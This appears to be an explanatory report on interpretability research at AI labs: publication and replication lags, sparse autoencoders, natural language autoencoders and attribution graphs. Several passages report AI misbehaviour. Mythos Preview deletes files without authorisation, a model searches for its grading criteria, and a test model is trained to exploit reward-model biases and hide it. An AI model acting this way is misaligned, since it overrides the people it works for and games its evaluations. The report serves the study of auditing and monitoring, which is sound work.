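The mention lag for NLAs ended on 5 February 2026. No public document dates their first use inside Anthropic, but the models involved help narrow it down. The warm-start summaries came from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The February tool began as an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research, an outside tester, received an early version of that model on 24 January. If the February tool used the same recipe as the one in the paper, Anthropic probably built it between late 2025 and the end of January. The mention lag would then be between about one week and three months. It could be longer, since Anthropic had Opus 4.5 before the public did and may have tried earlier recipes with other summaries.

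The May paper may also describe a somewhat later version of the tool. The February version wrote 256 tokens per activation, while the versions in the paper write about 500. Labs keep improving a method while they write it up, so a "full description" often covers the method as it stood at publication rather than the version the lab relied on.

The idea behind the NLA dates to at least 2023, when Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Neither fact establishes when the method was first used in an audit, but both show that the measured lag depends heavily on what counts as the start.

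Around the same time, Chalnev independently developed Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of while preparing Anthropic's paper. The two methods are very similar, each with a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning for accurate reconstruction, and a penalty that limits drift. Anthropic's paper differs in several implementation details, in applying the method to frontier models, and in testing it as an auditing tool, including on a model with a planted hidden goal.

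The 91-day delay therefore did not keep the idea from other researchers for long, if at all. But outsiders had no other source for evidence that the method worked on Claude, or for its failure rate there. This information mattered most for judging the two system cards.

### Methods with other lags

Anthropic published a full account of emotion vectors five days before reporting their use in a system card. Emotion vectors are directions in activation space that correspond to emotions. The researchers find them by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters who feel different things. The paper, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, was published on 2 April 2026, and the Mythos Preview system card followed on 7 April.

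Anthropic used emotion vectors to study why Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting files. The researchers took real sessions in which this had happened, cut them off just before the destructive step, and let the model continue while they steered it with the vectors. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely, probably because the calm vectors also made the model stop and think less often. Readers could check how Anthropic had made the vectors.

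Even here, the order of publication doesn't establish the order of use. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February and ran these experiments on early versions, so it may well have been using emotion vectors in its audit for weeks before the paper came out.

Anthropic described persona vectors in July 2025, about eight months before it reported using them on Mythos Preview. These vectors represent personality traits, and researchers find them by comparing samples from models told to act out different personalities. In Mythos Preview, steering towards "cautious" or "perfectionist" made destructive actions less likely. When a method is published before its use is reported, a long gap does outsiders no harm because they already have the method.

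SAE monitoring of training is harder to date because Anthropic described it in stages. In the February card, Anthropic said it had chosen SAE features for concepts such as deception and distress, monitored them on a fraction of the transcripts from late in training, and used Claude to filter the flagged transcripts. In the April card, it added that a transcript was flagged if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

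Anthropic's monitoring showed Mythos Preview searching through files for its grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. Anthropic also said it had never run this kind of monitoring on such a scale before and had not used the features directly as a training signal. Outsiders can follow the procedure from this account and could try something similar on an open model. However, they would have to choose their own features and reference set, so it is debatable whether the description is full. If the April card counts as a full description, the lag from the February card was 61 days.

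Google DeepMind instead announced its use of probes in Gemini and described the method together, in the January 2026 paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The paper studies probes that detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, and the paper proposes new designs that handle long inputs better. The researchers report that their findings informed probes already running in public versions of Gemini. The description lag is therefore close to zero if nothing earlier mentioned the probes, but the mention lag is unknown.

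| Method | Use reported | Full description | Description lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview card | July 2025 | None: described about 8 months before the card |
| Emotion vectors | 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview card | 2 April 2026 | None: described 5 days before the card |
| Gemini probes | January 2026, in the paper | January 2026 | Close to zero |
| SAE monitoring of training | 5 February 2026, Opus 4.6 card | 7 April 2026, if the later card is full enough | 61 days or more |
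| NLAs | 5 February 2026, Opus 4.6 card, as "activation oracles" | 7 May 2026 | 91 days |

Five cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not a fair sample, because a lag can be measured only if the lab eventually describes the method. Methods that a lab uses but never mentions would have the longest lags, and they can't be included. "A few months at most" reasonably summarizes how long Anthropic took to describe the methods it both mentioned and went on to publish, but it would be a poor estimate for everything the company uses.

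The cases suggest that delay is most likely when a tool is new and needed immediately for an audit. A system card has to come out with its model, whether or not the paper on the tool is ready. Mentioning NLAs in the February card was better than leaving them out until Anthropic had finished the paper, because outsiders learned more. However, two more sentences about the reconstructor would have prevented the wrong inference. It is unclear whether Anthropic left them out to protect the paper's novelty or just because the card was already more than 200 pages long.

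### What Anthropic runs now

By December 2026, tools that turn activations into text had moved from audits into everyday monitoring. Lindsey reports that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on these tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team changed focus partly because of a worry about written reasoning that extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

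Outsiders know a fair amount about the underlying technology from the May paper and its code. The production monitors might use NLAs, or they might use the J-lens, which also expresses activations in words and probably takes much less compute to run.

The May paper is about audits and does not describe a production monitor, which would have to work differently because of the compute required. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain a single activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for even one transcript much longer than that. A monitor for live traffic would have to read only a few tokens per conversation, run only after a probe or another tool that needs less compute flags something, or use something other than a standard NLA.

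False alarms are another problem at this scale. In the evaluation-awareness study, a 4% rate on ordinary coding sessions was low enough to be useful. At that rate, a monitor would flag 40,000 of every million conversations, far more than people could read, so a production system presumably needs a stricter threshold or a second filter. Either would make it miss more real cases. The paper gives no miss rate for live traffic, and sampling only a few tokens can miss a lot. In the blackmail test, the NLA method found less awareness than a plain reading of the transcripts, because the 50 random tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model wrote that it was being tested.

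## Does academic research trail the labs, and by how much?

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only partly supports the common claim that academic research trails the labs. Outsiders published the main idea before the frontier labs did, but the labs were the first to apply it to very large models, and only they can study the closed models they deploy. Many of the outsiders worked at startups and non-profits rather than universities, so "academic" describes them only loosely.

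### Outsiders published the idea first

Sparse autoencoders are older than modern language models. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them to discover unknown concepts, traces them to work from the early 2010s that identified features such as edges in images.

In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues applied a close relative of the method to BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They worked at UC Berkeley, New York University and Facebook AI Research, so even this early paper came partly from a corporate lab. Dictionary learning treats each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and looks for the list that fits best. One direction they found responded to every sense of "left" at the bottom of the network, but by layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb, in the sense of leaving. As a detector of the verb, it had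 an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, about the same as a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

Interest grew after Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Amodei traces the basic idea to 2016 work by Arora and colleagues. If the idea is right, researchers need a way to find these directions.

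Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed one in December 2022, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was a startup, and they published unfinished results so that others could start building on them. Their autoencoder rebuilds an activation h from directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is never negative:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

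Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to explain each activation with few features.

With a real model, nobody knows the true features in advance. The three researchers therefore made artificial activations from known directions gᵢ, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and checked whether the autoencoder found them. For each true direction they took the most similar learned one, and averaged the similarities over all n true directions:

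score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1. To the researchers' slight surprise, this very simple method recovered the directions almost completely, as long as λ was in the right range. It was less clear how well the method worked on a small six-layer language model. Those results differed enough from the artificial case to need more experiments, which the researchers had little time to run. They called their next report, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, "very small and scrappy".

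Conjecture kept its code proprietary, so secrecy extended beyond the frontier labs. Other researchers rebuilt its experiment on artificial data and released their own code with a forum post, *Replication*. The post mentions that Trenton Bricken had also replicated the result at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's original report and was later first author of Anthropic's first major SAE paper.

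The clearest outside result came in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and released their code. They listed affiliations with EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, where Sharkey by then worked.

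They used a scoring method from OpenAI to measure whether features made sense. A language model reads text that activates a feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods find, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Individual scores were often low, such as 0.19 for a feature described as "legal terms and court case references".

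They also tested whether the features affected the model's answers. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should say "Bob". The researchers swapped in feature values from a version of the sentence with a different name. They needed to change fewer SAE features than directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

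### The labs took it to large models

Anthropic published its own paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on 4 October 2023. Its researchers studied a much smaller model than the outsiders had, with a single layer and 512 neurons. But they trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, over 1,000 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used for the SAEs in their name experiment, and found that more data made the features sharper. They also examined individual features in far more detail.

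Bricken and colleagues credited earlier outside reports with having "independently investigated" SAEs, and cited the manuscript by Cunningham and colleagues from the previous month. Bricken's team had been trying several approaches to superposition since Anthropic's 2022 paper, but the public record does not show when they first tried an SAE. The outsiders published first, with the Conjecture report appearing about ten months before Anthropic's paper, but Anthropic may have had the idea at around the same time as they did.

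The labs pulled ahead in scale. On 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the same model Anthropic's customers were using. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the SAEs were trained only on text. The researchers also worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between more features and longer training, which matters when a single run is expensive.

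OpenAI followed 16 days later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. They replaced the penalty λ with a rule that keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, an idea from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. This lets researchers choose the number of active features directly and avoids the penalty's tendency to shrink every feature's strength. Sixteen days is too short for such a project, so the two labs must have worked in parallel.

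About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working features of the "over 30 million" that Amodei mentions. OpenAI's SAE had half as many features in total, but only 7% were dead by the same definition, so it had more working features (about 15 million).

Neither SAE captured everything in its model. Anthropic's explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage to predictions with the damage from deleting the activations. The compute comparison seems more informative, because deleting the activations does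 so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well on the older measure.

| Published | Work | Where the researchers worked | Model studied | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | Universities and Facebook | BERT, 12 layers | Dictionary learning on a transformer's activations |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Startup | Artificial data and a six-layer model | A simple SAE recovers known features |
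| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Mostly non-profits | Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | Interpretable features in existing language models |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | One layer, 512 neurons | Much more data and detailed study of features |
| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | SAEs on a model in commercial use |
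| 6 June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4, size undisclosed | Direct control of sparsity, few dead features |

### Where SAEs stand in 2026

SAEs are now an ordinary tool with well-known weaknesses. They gave disappointing results on detecting harmful prompts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) showed a more basic problem. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from a trained model. This held across model sizes and layers. A feature that makes sense to people may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned.

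The case against studying single neurons has also weakened. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically, cites a 2026 result by Arora and colleagues that circuits built from plain neurons are about as sparse as those built from SAE features. If that result holds, some work on circuits may not need an SAE.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents them as a scalable way to break down activations, and Anthropic relied on SAE features in both of its system cards from early 2026. Outsiders and lab staff have both contributed to the rise and decline of the method's reputation, and it is hard to see a consistent lag in either direction.

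### How long peer review takes

Review lag was between about seven and eleven months for four works with usable dates.

Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems took about eight months to appear in a journal. Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper took about as long to reach ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where it appeared with a different order of authors (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Gao and colleagues presented OpenAI's paper at ICLR the following year. *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, first came out as a beta version (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and then appeared at the conference ICML (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

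| Work | First public version | Reviewed version | Review lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, SAEs on Pythia | September 2023 | ICLR, May 2024 | About 8 months |
| Gao and colleagues, SAEs on GPT-4 | June 2024 | ICLR, April 2025 | About 10½ months |
| *SAEBench* | December 2024 (beta) | ICML, July 2025 | About 7 months |
| Sharkey and colleagues, open problems | January 2025 | Journal, September 2025 | About 8 months |

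These figures probably overstate how long referees take, because a preprint may wait months for the next submission deadline and conferences announce their decisions well before they meet. The starting date is also debatable, since Karvonen and colleagues released a much improved version of *SAEBench* in March 2025, only four months before ICML. However, all four works passed review, and papers that are rejected and resubmitted would take longer.

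OpenAI had the longest of the four lags, so this small sample gives no sign that review delays outsiders more than labs. Review also doesn't seem to delay the spread of ideas much. Anthropic's researchers cited the Pythia paper within weeks, and OpenAI's cited *Scaling Monosemanticity* within 16 days. Anthropic took two years to post *Scaling Monosemanticity* as a preprint, in May 2026, long after the field had absorbed it.

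### Nobody seems to have counted properly

No one appears to have published a count of what share of interpretability papers comes from labs, or of how often researchers cite the labs' web pages, though both figures would be useful. Several studies come close, and their methods suggest why a good count is difficult.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that reverse-engineers networks, across three venues in 2025. That was 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. The paper does not split the count by affiliation, and counting papers at venues would miss work published only on a company's site, as Anthropic's two SAE papers above were.

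Counts that start from the companies have the opposite problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers by three leading developers but has no university comparison group. It included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. Under that rule, the review of open problems would not count as lab research because its first author works at Apollo, even though it has co-authors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

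The most direct comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies with six American universities, using a language model to help sort the papers. Many of the papers came from the research database OpenAlex, and the researchers added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The design is sensible for comparing companies with universities, but it leaves out non-profits and startups. None of the organisations behind the Conjecture report or the Pythia paper is among the 11, so two of the most important early works on SAEs would belong to neither side.

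Studies of AI in general can't fill the gap:

- HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* sorts 399,881 AI papers into academic, industry and hybrid work, which is the right kind of split, but the papers end in 2021.
- *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most first authors of joint papers at two top conferences were at universities. The most active companies were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, so this reveals little about Anthropic or OpenAI.

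For citations, the closest substitute is *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which covers interpretability and analysis papers at two language-processing conferences. Only 37% of the citations to these papers came from other papers of the same kind, so the work clearly had readers elsewhere. The figure is not split by lab and does not cover web pages. Identifying the papers was also hard. The researchers' classifier was right on 87.8% of the 556 papers they checked by hand, but 506 of the 556 were not interpretability papers, so a classifier that rejected every paper would have scored 91%. The researchers therefore reported other accuracy measures.

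### The two sides share people

A precise count might still mislead, because the same people keep appearing in both academia and the labs. The review of open problems had 29 authors from 18 organisations. By listed affiliation, five were at frontier labs (three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind), nine were at universities, and 15 were at non-profits, startups and similar groups. Apollo Research coordinated the work for Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. In the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, only one of 27 authors lists a frontier lab, and she also lists MIT. These are broad reviews, so they probably have a wider mix of authors than ordinary papers.

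Staff moves also make it harder to separate outside research from lab research. Hoagy Cunningham was first author on the outsiders' paper in September 2023 and co-authored Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* eight months later. Jeffrey Wu was a core researcher on OpenAI's SAE paper and was at Anthropic by the time the review of open problems came out. When a lab hires someone like Cunningham, it gains the skills behind an outside result, and outsiders lose a researcher who was free to publish everything.

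Fellowships and training programmes do something similar at an earlier stage. MATS, which Cunningham listed on the Pythia paper, pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the original method for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A paper from such a programme could reasonably be classed as academic, independent or lab research, and the choice can depend on where its first author goes next.

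Universities may also be doing less interpretability research than they could. Amodei calls the field a natural fit for academics but says it sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" from them. His example is a report that ICML rejected a popular interpretability workshop for reasons that looked like a pretext. This is thin evidence, because he qualifies the report with "if true" and was recruiting for Anthropic in the same essay. If he is right, academic priorities cause part of any university lag, and that part would remain even if the labs published everything.

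### Ideas, scale and deployed models

Outsiders show little sign of trailing the labs on ideas. They published on SAEs about ten months before Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues described activation oracles before Anthropic first mentioned its own version, and Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to an NLA. Ideas have also come from the labs, including those in the 2022 paper that prompted Conjecture's work. This comparison covers only published methods, so the true position may be less favourable to outsiders.

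The labs have had a large lead in **scale**. One of the main sets of SAEs in the Pythia paper had twice as many features as the activation had dimensions, or 1,024 features for the smaller model. Eight months later, Anthropic's largest SAE had about 33,000 times as many, or about 11,000 times if only the working features count. This gap doesn't translate into months or years, because outsiders with enough money and a large open-weight model could close much of it quickly, while those without either might never close it.

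Outsiders are not catching up with the labs in knowledge of deployed models. They can now train a better sparse autoencoder than the one Anthropic used in 2024, but they can't train one on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic posted its 2024 paper, "Scaling Monosemanticity", as a preprint two years later and still left out the model's size and the units on some of the plots.

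## What can outsiders reconstruct from what labs publish?

Outsiders can usually rebuild a published method on an open-weight model, sometimes within weeks. They can rarely check what a lab found when it applied the method to its own closed model, and they can hardly ever tell which version of the method the lab uses today. People sometimes mistake a working copy on a small model for confirmation of a result about Claude.

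| Task | Weights and activations | Training data | Settings | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a method | Any suitable open-weight model | Generic text is usually enough | A full description, with gaps filled by experiment | From one free online GPU to a small cluster |
| Check a finding about a closed model | Those of the same model, ideally the same snapshot | Sometimes needed to trace a cause | Exact prompts, layer and sampling settings | Similar to the lab's |
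| Know what a lab runs today | Not enough by themselves | Not enough by itself | A dated, specific statement from the lab | None |

Money helps a lot with the first task. It helps much less with the second, because Claude's customers receive text and not activations.

### Rebuilding attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are a good test of the first task because several groups rebuilt them and wrote about the results. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's five-step method on 27 March 2025. The method concentrates on a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that process each token separately. Attention, the other main part, moves information between tokens.

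1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using sparse features. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The imitated output at layer 3, for example, is

   ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

   where a₁ lists the feature activities at layer 1 and W₁₃ holds the learned weights that carry them to layer 3.
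2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For the prompt they are studying, they also freeze the attention pattern and add an "error node" wherever the imitation is wrong, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
3. They calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one. With so much frozen, this is the source feature's activity times a fixed weight. A feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the target's input.
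4. They prune the graph. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten, while the graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They change features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The match with the original model depends heavily on the error nodes. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. That was on fairly hard prompts, which the original got right but was not very confident about.

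Ameisen and colleagues published training advice, details of the pruning and the code for their interactive display. Outsiders had no public program for computing the graphs until 29 May, when Anthropic published *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The replication lag, counted from 27 March, was therefore 63 days.

This figure shows when outsiders got a working version, but it is weak evidence that the paper alone was enough to build one. The library's developers, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and two of the original researchers mentored them. EleutherAI released a separate library and Goodfire built its own version internally, which is better evidence that the paper was enough.

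### What reproduced, and what didn't

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated two of Anthropic's findings using Gemma-2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. One was the Dallas example, where the graph again contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they reversed and amplified the Texas features and boosted features for California, the model's top answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%).

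The other finding was that a model represents a concept separately from the language it will use to express it. Gemma normally completes "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto", the Spanish for basketball. When the researchers suppressed the features for Spanish, it continued in English but still wrote about basketball.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, which runs the interpretability site Neuronpedia, then shared their findings in a joint report. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the report on 6 August. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote in the report's introduction that several organisations had replicated the method. According to the section on replications, these organisations reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though nobody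 could interpret some parts.

The report is also frank about the disappointments:

- The small models did less interesting things than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there was less to find.
- In many cases, error nodes were so common that they blocked the researchers from tracing the important steps.
- Transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. Other work suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition showed something more like a lookup table.
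- Each graph explains one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

Nobody had yet reproduced two extensions of the method, including one that covers attention, on open models. Neuronpedia has since added the OpenMOSS group's tool for tracing circuits with attention. So outsiders can close this kind of gap without further help from the original lab.

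Computing requirements are a more persistent problem. Using the library on Gemma-2 2B takes one GPU with 15 GB of memory, so Google's free online service is enough. Training new transcoders is much harder. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take over 130 TB. There are ways to avoid storing them all, such as keeping only a small rolling buffer, but the library's own tests stopped at models of 14 billion parameters.

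### Rebuilding natural language autoencoders

The replication lag for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) was zero days, because Anthropic released the paper with code and already-trained NLAs for open models. Outsiders need considerable hardware to train their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A well-funded university group could probably manage that, but many others could not.

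University researchers soon tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in ways the original paper had not. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, worked with four models from three families. They gave NLAs the difference between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a copy trained to hide a secret word. The explanations revealed the word in most cases. This is good evidence that researchers outside Anthropic can use NLAs on models Anthropic did not build.

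### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

An earlier Anthropic study, one of its best-known uses of attribution graphs, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Like Opus 4.6, Haiku seemed to choose its rhyme, "rabbit", at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

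Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that the work on Haiku "cannot be independently reproduced", because the model is proprietary and the technique is complex. They and others looked for the same behaviour in open models and got rather different results.

Maar and colleagues used simple steering on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between average activations for lines ending in two different sounds and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the eventual rhyme and some of the words before it, and they concluded that even 1-billion-parameter models plan.

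In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs to study Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't seem to prepare for it, since the model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original lead-in as from the one written after the change. Hanna and Ameisen interpreted this as a lack of strong planning.

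To find where models hold information about the rhyme, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models kept attending to the rhyme word itself. Jacopin (2026) reports a sharp effect at a single position in two small models, the last token of the prompt, whereas Anthropic had found it at the line break.

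Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. All four results could be right even if Claude 3.5 Haiku plans as Anthropic described. The outsiders could not test that original claim, but they learned how widely the finding applies, which is arguably more useful scientifically.

Anthropic's own staff were able to run the test on Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their edit from rabbit to mouse, this time replacing the activation at the line break instead of steering it. Haiku then consistently rhymed with "mouse", but the same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. The Haiku test used an NLA trained at the layer where their colleagues had located the planning, while the Opus test used the layer on which its NLA had been trained, which may not be where planning matters most.

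### An audit that depended on the layer

The choice of layer mattered even more in the NLA paper's auditing experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training.

The model's training had two stages. In the first, it read made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

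An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, with different combinations of four tools in different runs: conversation with the model, a search of the training data, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and an NLA. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, according to Anthropic. In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, read the NLA explanations of the response, and found a mention of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea behind it. NLAs helped, but agents using them still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs gave no benefit when the agent could search only the first-stage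 documents, where it often found the fictional paper almost immediately.

The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, which the researchers chose because Anthropic had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs at two-thirds depth, the usual position for Claude, produced text that mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An outsider who used that usual depth would have concluded that the method can't find this motive. The amount of training may also matter, since mentions of reward models spiked about halfway through training for reasons the researchers don't understand.

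An SAE's usefulness can also depend on its training data. In earlier audits of the same kind of model, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the data used to make the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the fictional paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may essentially be a complicated way to search for incriminating data. If so, an SAE is least helpful when nobody knows which data to include.

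The NLA did not need those documents in its own training data, but it began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the model's knowledge. An NLA made from ordinary Haiku might have done worse. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some outside evidence on how well NLAs transfer between versions of a model. It describes verbalizers trained on four base models and applied unchanged to twelve fine-tuned copies, each hiding a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. This suggests a verbalizer can still work after its target model has had some fine-tuning, although a single hidden word is much simpler than a hidden motive.

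Outsiders could repeat this design on an open model, including the fictional paper, and learn whether NLAs help in general. For a deployed Claude model, they can't search for the right layer, and they don't know whether a tool's training data included the relevant documents. So if Anthropic reports that a tool found no hidden motive, outsiders can't tell whether the model has none or the tool failed to detect it.

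### What outsiders can check by argument

Outsiders can still ask whether a lab's conclusions follow from its published results. Šekrst and Geld (2026) do this for NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that accurate reconstruction of an activation shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify it. The explanation might still misdescribe what the activation does in the model.

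In discussing Anthropic's evidence on evaluation awareness, Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that the experiment with more realistic prompts does not establish that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way.

This objection seems right about what the experiments prove. It matters less for some practical uses, because a lab may want to know that a model distinguishes tests from real use, whatever the model "believes". Šekrst and Geld needed no access to Claude to raise the objection. More access would help outsiders check the data, but people with all the data could still disagree about whether the objection is right.

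Tests on open models may also fail to carry over to frontier models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pieces of writing and asked it for facts such as the author's native language. It usually answered more accurately when it saw NLA explanations of its own activations than when it saw the text, which suggests that NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, leaving NLAs less to reveal. Running the test on a frontier model would require finding facts that the model knows but can't report.

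### What a system card lets readers infer

A system card that mentions NLAs shows that Anthropic tried some version of them on some snapshot of the model. Readers can't infer that Anthropic still uses the same version, or that it uses NLAs for anything else.

The NLAs released for open models already differed from Claude's at release. In the reinforcement learning stage, Anthropic gave activations from chat data a 50% weight for the open models, while for Claude it used about 95% pretraining-like text, plus some transcripts from earlier Claude models. Outsiders who study the released NLAs are therefore studying tools similar, but not identical, to the one used in the audits.

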